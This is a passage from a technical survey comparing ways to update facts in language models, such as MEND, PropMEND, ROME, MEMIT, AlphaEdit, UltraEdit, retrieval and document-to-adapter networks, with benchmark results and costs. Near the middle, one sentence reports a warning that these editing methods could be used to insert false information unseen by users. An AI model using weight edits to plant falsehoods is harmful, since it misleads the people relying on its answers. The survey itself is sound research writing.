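When the entities and relations are familiar, PropMEND does as well as placing the story in the prompt. When both are new, it scores less than nine points above the unedited model and 34 points below prompting with the story. Specificity also falls slightly on new material. Accuracy on direct questions drops from 91.1% to 85.8% when both are new, but rises from 91.2% to 93.6% when both are familiar.

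The last row suggests that the editor does not learn a general way to connect a new fact with existing knowledge. Liu and colleagues increased the number of training stories from 4,000 to 30,000 and the size of the editor from 163 million to 3.4 billion parameters, more than twice the size of the model it edits. The score for familiar entities and relations rose to 98.5%, but the score when both were new hardly changed. If the editor had learned a general method, more training should have raised that score too.

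The editor may instead have learned which answers to strengthen for each familiar entity. Whenever a story mentions the United States, for example, it could strengthen "US dollar", "Washington" and "English" as answers to questions about the story's subject. Such associations would still be useful for updates that resemble the training data. They cannot be the whole explanation, since PropMEND also gains more than 20 points when only the relations are new.

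To find out which changes matter, Liu and colleagues altered a version of PropMEND that edits five blocks in the middle and upper part of the model.

| Version | Both seen in training | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropMEND, five blocks | 56.7 | 30.6 | 28.4 | 14.0 |
| Outer loss on rephrasings | 10.6 | 9.3 | 12.6 | 10.2 |
| Inner loss on answer tokens only | 42.5 | 30.0 | 22.7 | 14.7 |
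| Top five blocks edited instead | 41.2 | 21.1 | 18.2 | 9.9 |

Training on implied questions accounts for nearly all of PropMEND's gain. Without it, PropMEND propagates edits no better than MEND. Editing lower blocks helps in every column, which fits the idea that the model needs later layers to look up the second fact. Computing the inner loss on the whole text helps mainly with familiar entities and relations.

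Liu and colleagues obtained similar results with Llama 3.2 models of one and three billion parameters, but they did not test larger models or make more than one update at a time. PropMEND's training, like MEND's, starts every update from the original weights, so it may well have the same trouble with sequences of updates. The method is most convincing where someone can predict which kinds of facts will change and collect training questions about them.

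### General ability after thousands of edits

Questions about facts can miss damage caused by editing, so several groups also test edited models on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

Gu and colleagues gave Llama 3 four such tests during 20,000 zsRE edits: MMLU, judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognising paraphrases, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With fine-tuning and AlphaEdit, performance fell substantially on all four as edits accumulated. With RLEdit, it fell notably on the last task but was more stable on the others. With UltraEdit, it stayed close to the unedited model's. Ma and colleagues used five GLUE tasks and up to 30,000 edits. Performance was largely preserved with RLEdit, UltraEdit and StableEdit but fell rapidly with the other methods.

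RLEdit does better in these results than in the HiEdit paper, which found sharp drops on most general tests after 5,000 edits. Batch size may explain the difference. Gu et al. and Ma et al. applied 100 edits at a time, whereas the main tests in the HiEdit paper applied them one at a time.

Ma and colleagues also compared the models' final-layer vectors for 1,000 unrelated factual prompts before and after editing. StableEdit and UltraEdit shifted the vectors little, but RLEdit shifted them visibly, especially on Mistral. RLEdit can therefore alter a model's internal representations more than the GLUE scores suggest.

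UltraEdit even improved Llama 3's performance at recognising paraphrases. Gu and colleagues attribute this partly to an objective that makes the model treat rephrasings alike, but UltraEdit computes its updates from the edited questions alone and uses rephrasings only to measure the scores. A simpler explanation is that editing gave the model practice at giving short answers. If so, these tests are vulnerable to the same distortion as the specificity scores.

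These tests also all accept a single label or letter as the answer, so they reveal little about longer writing. Yang and colleagues found that a single edit can make a model repeat itself or ramble after a correct answer. In preliminary tests, Liu and colleagues found that PropMEND tended to make longer answers worse. A model could keep its GLUE and MMLU scores through thousands of edits and still have either problem.

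## Costs and trade-offs against other ways of updating facts

A MEND editor takes up to a day to train, and then makes each edit in a fraction of a second. Other methods skip this training and calculate each edit separately, or leave the model's weights unchanged and store the new facts outside the model.

### ROME and MEMIT: locate the layers, then solve for the change

ROME and its successor MEMIT have no trained editor and rely instead on an experiment that locates the layers where a model retrieves facts. Meng and colleagues give the model the start of a true statement, such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and add noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, which makes "basketball" less likely. They then restore one original vector at a time, each for a single token at a single layer, and measure how much of the lost probability returns. Over 501 statements, restoring vectors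 at the subject's last token had a large effect in GPT-J, and much of that effect depended on the feed-forward parts of layers 3 to 8.

To make an edit, ROME and MEMIT both search for a change to the model's internal vector at the subject's last token that makes the model produce the new answer. The search uses gradient descent to minimize −log p(y | x), where x is the prompt and y is the new answer, averaged over copies of the prompt with different random text in front. On GPT-J, ROME's search takes 20 steps per fact, slightly fewer than MEMIT's.

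ROME then changes one feed-forward matrix. Let u be the matrix's input at the subject's last token, d the output change that the search found, and C the average of uuᵀ over ordinary text. The update is

ΔW = d (C⁻¹u)ᵀ / (uᵀC⁻¹u).

Multiplying ROME's update by u gives exactly d. Like a one-token MEND update, it is a rank-1 matrix, with C⁻¹u in place of ũ. The factor C⁻¹ scales down directions that are common in ordinary text, so the edit affects them less. MEND learns from examples of good edits how to change u, while ROME uses a fixed rule based on text statistics.

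MEMIT spreads the change over layers 3 to 8 and fits many edits at once, using the least-squares formula that inspired MALMEN. It matches each desired output only approximately. ROME matches the output exactly and generalizes better when there are few edits, but it makes them one after another, and its scores on GPT-J began to fall at 32 edits.

Meng and colleagues' method requires the user to mark the subject in every edit. The CounterFact edit about Percy Snow, for example, consists of a prompt with a gap, the name that fills the gap and the new answer, "goaltender". Meng and colleagues state that the method covers only relations between a subject and an object, not mathematical, procedural or spatial knowledge. MEND needs only an input and the desired output, so it can also edit a fact-checking label or a ten-token continuation of a passage.

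The choice of layers affects how well MEMIT works. Meng and colleagues tried five sets of layers, and the one near the end of the model did considerably worse than the four in the region they had located. However, Tan and colleagues cite later evidence that this kind of localization experiment gives little indication of which layer is best to edit, and MEND works well when it edits the last blocks.

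### AlphaEdit: change only unused directions

AlphaEdit starts from MEMIT's least-squares problem but restricts the solution. It collects the inputs u that a sample of existing knowledge produces at a layer and finds the directions in which these inputs have almost no component. A matrix P projects vectors onto those directions, and AlphaEdit allows only weight changes of the form SP, for some matrix S. Because Pu is close to zero for the sampled inputs, SPu is too, and the layer's output for them stays almost the same.

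Suppose an edit must lower the output for the input (0.8, 0.6) by 1, and the existing knowledge has the input (0, 1). The smallest weight change that does this is (−0.8, −0.6), which also lowers the output for (0, 1) by 0.6. AlphaEdit's restriction allows only the first entry to change, so the solution becomes (−1.25, 0), which makes the full edit and leaves the other output unchanged.

The restricted change is 25% larger, so it has more effect on any input that the sample did not cover. All edits must also share the unused directions, which may be why AlphaEdit's efficacy on zsRE fell as edits accumulated in the RLEdit paper's tests.

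### UltraEdit: the same two vectors without a trained editor

UltraEdit uses u and δ, as MEND does, but has no editor network to train. It joins the two vectors into z and applies running normalisation, which rescales each entry with a mean m and standard deviation σ that change as edits arrive:

z̃ = (z − m)/σ, with m ← m + (n/N)(z̄ − m).

Here n is the number of new edits, N is the total so far, including the new ones, and z̄ is the average of the new vectors. Like MALMEN, UltraEdit then solves a regularised least-squares problem, but it calculates the targets directly from the normalised vectors.

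Ma and colleagues found that UltraEdit, RLEdit and MALMEN all collapse when running normalisation is removed. They also found that the second half of a sequence of edits went worse on its own than when it followed the first half. They attribute this to the earlier edits improving the estimates of m and σ, and they prove that the estimation error shrinks if the gradients' distribution changes slowly enough. Their own method, StableEdit, therefore starts with a few warm-up edits. It also corrects for correlations between entries, which dividing each entry by its own σ does not do.

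If methods that compute updates with a formula continue to work well, a trained network may be unnecessary for editing long sequences of simple facts. An editor can still be trained for goals that a formula leaves out, such as PropMEND's goal of changing the answers that follow from a new fact.

### SERAC and retrieval: keep the facts outside the weights

SERAC, by the group that developed MEND, stores edits in a list and never changes the original model. When a question arrives, a trained classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit applies to it. If an edit probably applies, a second, smaller model answers, using the question and that edit as input. Otherwise, the original model answers.

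Deleting an entry from the list undoes an edit completely, and answers to unrelated questions can change only when the classifier makes a mistake. But both extra models need training on example edits, the classifier has to run on every question, and the second model's ability limits the quality of answers about edited facts.

Retrieval does not need the second model. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, store each new fact as a question and answer, together with a vector that a ready-made embedding model computes from the question. For a new question, their system finds the two stored questions with the most similar vectors and puts them and their answers in the prompt, and the original model answers. This needs no training, but it makes every prompt longer.

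*Transformer-Patcher* falls between the two approaches. It adds one neuron to the last feed-forward layer for each mistake and trains the neuron to respond only to inputs that the correction covers.

### How long the edits take

The table shows published times for editing GPT-J. The first four rows come from Meng and colleagues, who used A6000 GPUs, and the last two from Tan and colleagues, who used one A100.

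| Method | Edits | Total time | Seconds per edit | Editor training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 10,000 | 98 seconds | 0.01 | excluded |
| Fine-tuning | 10,000 | 29 minutes | 0.17 | none needed |
| MEMIT | 10,000 | 7.44 hours | 2.7 | none needed |
| ROME | 10,000 | 12.29 hours | 4.4 | none needed |
| MALMEN | 16,384 | 12.25 hours | 2.7 | included |
| MEMIT | 16,384 | 33.75 hours | 7.4 | none needed |

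MEND's 98 seconds is a poor measure of the time it needs, because Meng and colleagues had already trained the editor and the edits mostly failed at that scale. If training takes a full day, MEND has to make about 32,000 edits before its average time per edit, including training, falls below MEMIT's 2.7 seconds. A single editor can make that many edits if each one is applied separately to the original model, but not if they all have to work in the same model.

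The comparison between MALMEN and MEMIT is fairer because it includes training time and both methods made most of the edits successfully. MALMEN took a little over a third of MEMIT's time. But MEMIT took almost three times as long per edit in this test as in its developers' own test, even though this one used a faster processor, the A100, so the result depends heavily on the implementation.

MEMIT could also run much faster. The searches for the wanted vectors took 6.54 of its 7.44 hours, and the code ran them one after another. Meng and colleagues point out that these searches are independent and could run in parallel. Inverting a large matrix took most of the remaining 0.9 hours.

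When more facts arrive after the first batch of edits, MEMIT needs no preparation to add them, whereas a MALMEN user would have to train a new editor or go back to the original weights and apply the old and new edits together.

### What each method needs from its user

| Method | Preparation for each model | What the user supplies for an edit | Undoing one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND, MALMEN, RLEdit | Train an editor on thousands of examples | Question and answer | Difficult after later edits |
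| ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit | Choose layers and collect text statistics | Prompt, marked subject and answer | Difficult after later edits |
| UltraEdit | Choose layers | Question and answer | Difficult after later edits |
| SERAC | Train a classifier and a second model | Question and answer | Delete the entry |
| Retrieval | None | Question and answer, or other text | Delete the entry |

Finding suitable training examples can be a serious obstacle to using the MEND family. The examples must include rephrasings and unrelated questions, and they should resemble the later edits. Someone with 50 corrections to make and no suitable dataset would do better with one of the other methods.

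Weight changes can sometimes be undone. A user who keeps the vectors of a MEND update can subtract it later, which restores the model exactly if no other edit has followed. Subtraction works less well after a long sequence of edits, because the later edits were fitted to a model that contained the earlier one. MALMEN and MEMIT combine a whole batch of edits in one matrix, with no separate part for each fact that could be subtracted.

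Editing a model's weights does not lengthen the prompt or require a second system when the model runs. But users cannot see the edit, and Meng and colleagues warn that someone could use the same methods to insert false information.

### Half a million real updates

Thede and colleagues compared several of these approaches on WikiBigEdit, which contains 506,035 questions and answers based on changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. They split the changes into eight periods and tested the models after each.

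One comparison with retrieval tested four editing methods: ROME, its revision R-ROME, MEMIT, and WISE, which keeps its edits in a separate copy of some weights. On Llama 2, the first three collapsed within a few hundred edits. WISE matched retrieval for fewer than 500 edits, but its accuracy then fell to the unedited model's level within 10,000 edits.

They also trained LoRA adapters, with ten passes over the data for each period. In one version, the same adapter continued from one period to the next. In another, they merged the result into the model after each period:

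W_new = 0.75 W_old + 0.25 W_trained.

The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, in percent, averaged over the eight periods.

| Method | Edited questions | Rephrased | In a character's voice | Two facts combined | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 46.9 | 44.3 | 40.1 | 44.3 | 46.9 |
| Retrieval | 99.2 | 86.2 | 74.6 | 49.7 | 56.3 |
| LoRA, continued | 62.8 | 56.3 | 46.7 | 43.2 | 46.0 |
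| LoRA, merged | 64.8 | 59.8 | 55.7 | 47.7 | 58.2 |

Retrieval scores far higher on the edited questions and their rephrasings. Its 99.2% on the edited questions is unsurprising, because the store contains each exact question and its answer. The 86.2% on rephrasings is better evidence that the method works.

The score on unrelated questions rose by about nine points with retrieval, although the weights had not changed. The retrieved pairs probably showed the model what kind of answer the test expects, which also raises specificity after thousands of weight edits. The scores probably also give credit for partly correct answers, since the unedited model scores 46.9% even though Thede and colleagues report that models could not solve 82% of the questions.

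Retrieval helped little with questions that combine two facts, because such a question leaves out the entity that connects them. The system found both facts for only 10% of these questions, and even then the models struggled to combine them. Accuracy on rephrasings of older facts also fell as the store grew, because the search returned more irrelevant entries. Interference can therefore also occur in a store outside the model, though less than in the weights.

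Retrieval roughly doubled the time to answer a question. LoRA added almost no time, so it may suit a model that answers a very large number of questions. The continued adapter worked well for about 100,000 updates and then declined, and on Mistral it left the model less accurate than before any update. The merged version learned more slowly but kept improving on older facts.

Thede and colleagues did not test MEND or any method built on it, so their results do not show that all weight editing fails at this scale. UltraEdit's score on WikiBigEdit rephrasings with Llama 3 falls between the scores of merged LoRA and retrieval, but the comparison is loose because UltraEdit's test used far fewer edits and its unedited model scored lower. A new editing method still has to do better than retrieval and LoRA, but most editing papers compare only with other editing methods.

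### Networks that write an adapter from a document

Since February 2026, several groups have published networks that take a whole document as input and produce a LoRA adapter in one pass. A language model with this adapter can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) runs the document through the frozen language model and collects every token's vector at each layer. A trained network with 309 million parameters condenses each layer's vectors into eight, and turns each of the eight into one row of a matrix A and one column of a matrix B. The product BA, which has rank 8, is the change to that layer's second feed-forward matrix. The network processes a long document one section at a time and adds up the changes.

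Training minimises the average over many documents c and questions x of

KL(p(· | x, c; θ) ‖ p(· | x; θ + H(c))),

where H(c) is the adapter. The adapted model thus learns to answer as the original model does with the document in front of it.

MEND and Doc-to-LoRA both keep the language model frozen during training and backpropagate the changed model's error through the new weights into a small network. Both also write the change as a sum of rank-1 matrices. Doc-to-LoRA doesn't take a gradient as input, so it can write an adapter without a backward pass or a target answer. However, the change needed in the model's outputs must be inferred from the text alone, whereas in MEND δ indicates it directly. PropMEND is the method most similar to Doc-to-LoRA, since it also takes plain text and trains on questions about it.

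MEND uses KL divergence in its locality loss to keep answers to unrelated questions the same, whereas Doc-to-LoRA uses it to teach the document's content. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that their network may have learned to treat every later question as being about the document, which MEND's locality loss would penalise.

On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the adapted two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reached 82.5% of the score it gets with the passage in the prompt. Writing an adapter took less than a second, not counting the network's training. Training a separate adapter for each passage took about 40 seconds using the test question and more than 100 seconds using generated questions. The savings are largest for long texts. Putting a 128,000-token document in the prompt took more than 12 GB of additional memory, while the adapted model needed less than 50 MB.

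Related networks differ mainly in how they process the text. *SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reuses the language model's own layers as part of the network that generates the adapter, and *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) generates the weights for all layers jointly.

Adding adapters together causes the same problem as adding MEND's updates. Derehag (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis*, gave a model the adapters of several documents, only one of which contained the answer. Each adapter acts on every question, even when its document is irrelevant, and accuracy fell sharply as the number of documents grew. In one experiment on Gemma 2, all the adapters acted in the first eight layers, and only the adapter for the document with the answer acted after that. The F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 0.611 with eight documents to 0.111 with 16. Scaling the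 adapters down as their number grew did not stop the decline.

The model makes errors with an adapter even when there is only one document. In another of Derehag's tests, F1 was 0.755 with the adapter and 0.882 with the text in the prompt. When the model used the adapter and got a question wrong that it could answer from the text, 46% of its answers were correct for a different question about the same passage. The adapter had evidently stored the facts without reliably matching them to the right questions.

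MALMEN replaced MEND's sum of separate weight updates with a least-squares solution. *Latent Merger* (2026) uses a small trained module to combine the documents' internal representations before the network writes a single adapter, which worked better than merging finished adapters. Derehag wrote one adapter for all of a user's stored notes. Accuracy on a personalisation test was 39.1%, against 39.0% with the notes in the prompt. The savings were modest because other retrieved text still had to stay in the prompt.

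### The largest models

The largest model in MEND's tests was T5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters, in 2021. The main tests of MALMEN, RLEdit and HiEdit used models of at most nine billion parameters. MEMIT has been tested on a larger model, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, where its efficacy was 97.2% after 10,000 CounterFact edits.

*Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to write adapters for the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek v4 Flash, the largest model targeted this way. It puts the previous record at 14 billion. About nine tenths of the network is independent of the language model, so a whole new network isn't needed for each model. Devine and colleagues trained this part with little compute on five models with one to three billion parameters. They then added new input and output layers for DeepSeek and continued training on 64 H200 processors for about three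 days, or roughly 4,600 processor-hours.

A smaller experiment with 64-token documents kept the shared part fixed and trained only the new layers. The adapted model predicted over 90% of the tokens correctly, while a network trained from scratch for the same number of steps stayed below 75%. Nobody has yet shown that a MEND editor can be transferred between models this way, but its two blocks might allow something similar, with new layers to fit each model's u and δ.

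For documents of up to 4,096 tokens, DeepSeek v4 Flash predicted 84.9% of the tokens correctly with the adapter and 63.4% without it. The method fails on texts longer than it was trained for, and at 16,384 tokens accuracy with the adapter was 22–25%, far below the unmodified model's. Devine and colleagues measured only how well the model predicts each token of a document when given the correct preceding tokens. Their result shows that a trained network can write a few pages of text into a very large model's weights. They did not test whether the model can then answer questions about the text or whether its other answers stay the same.
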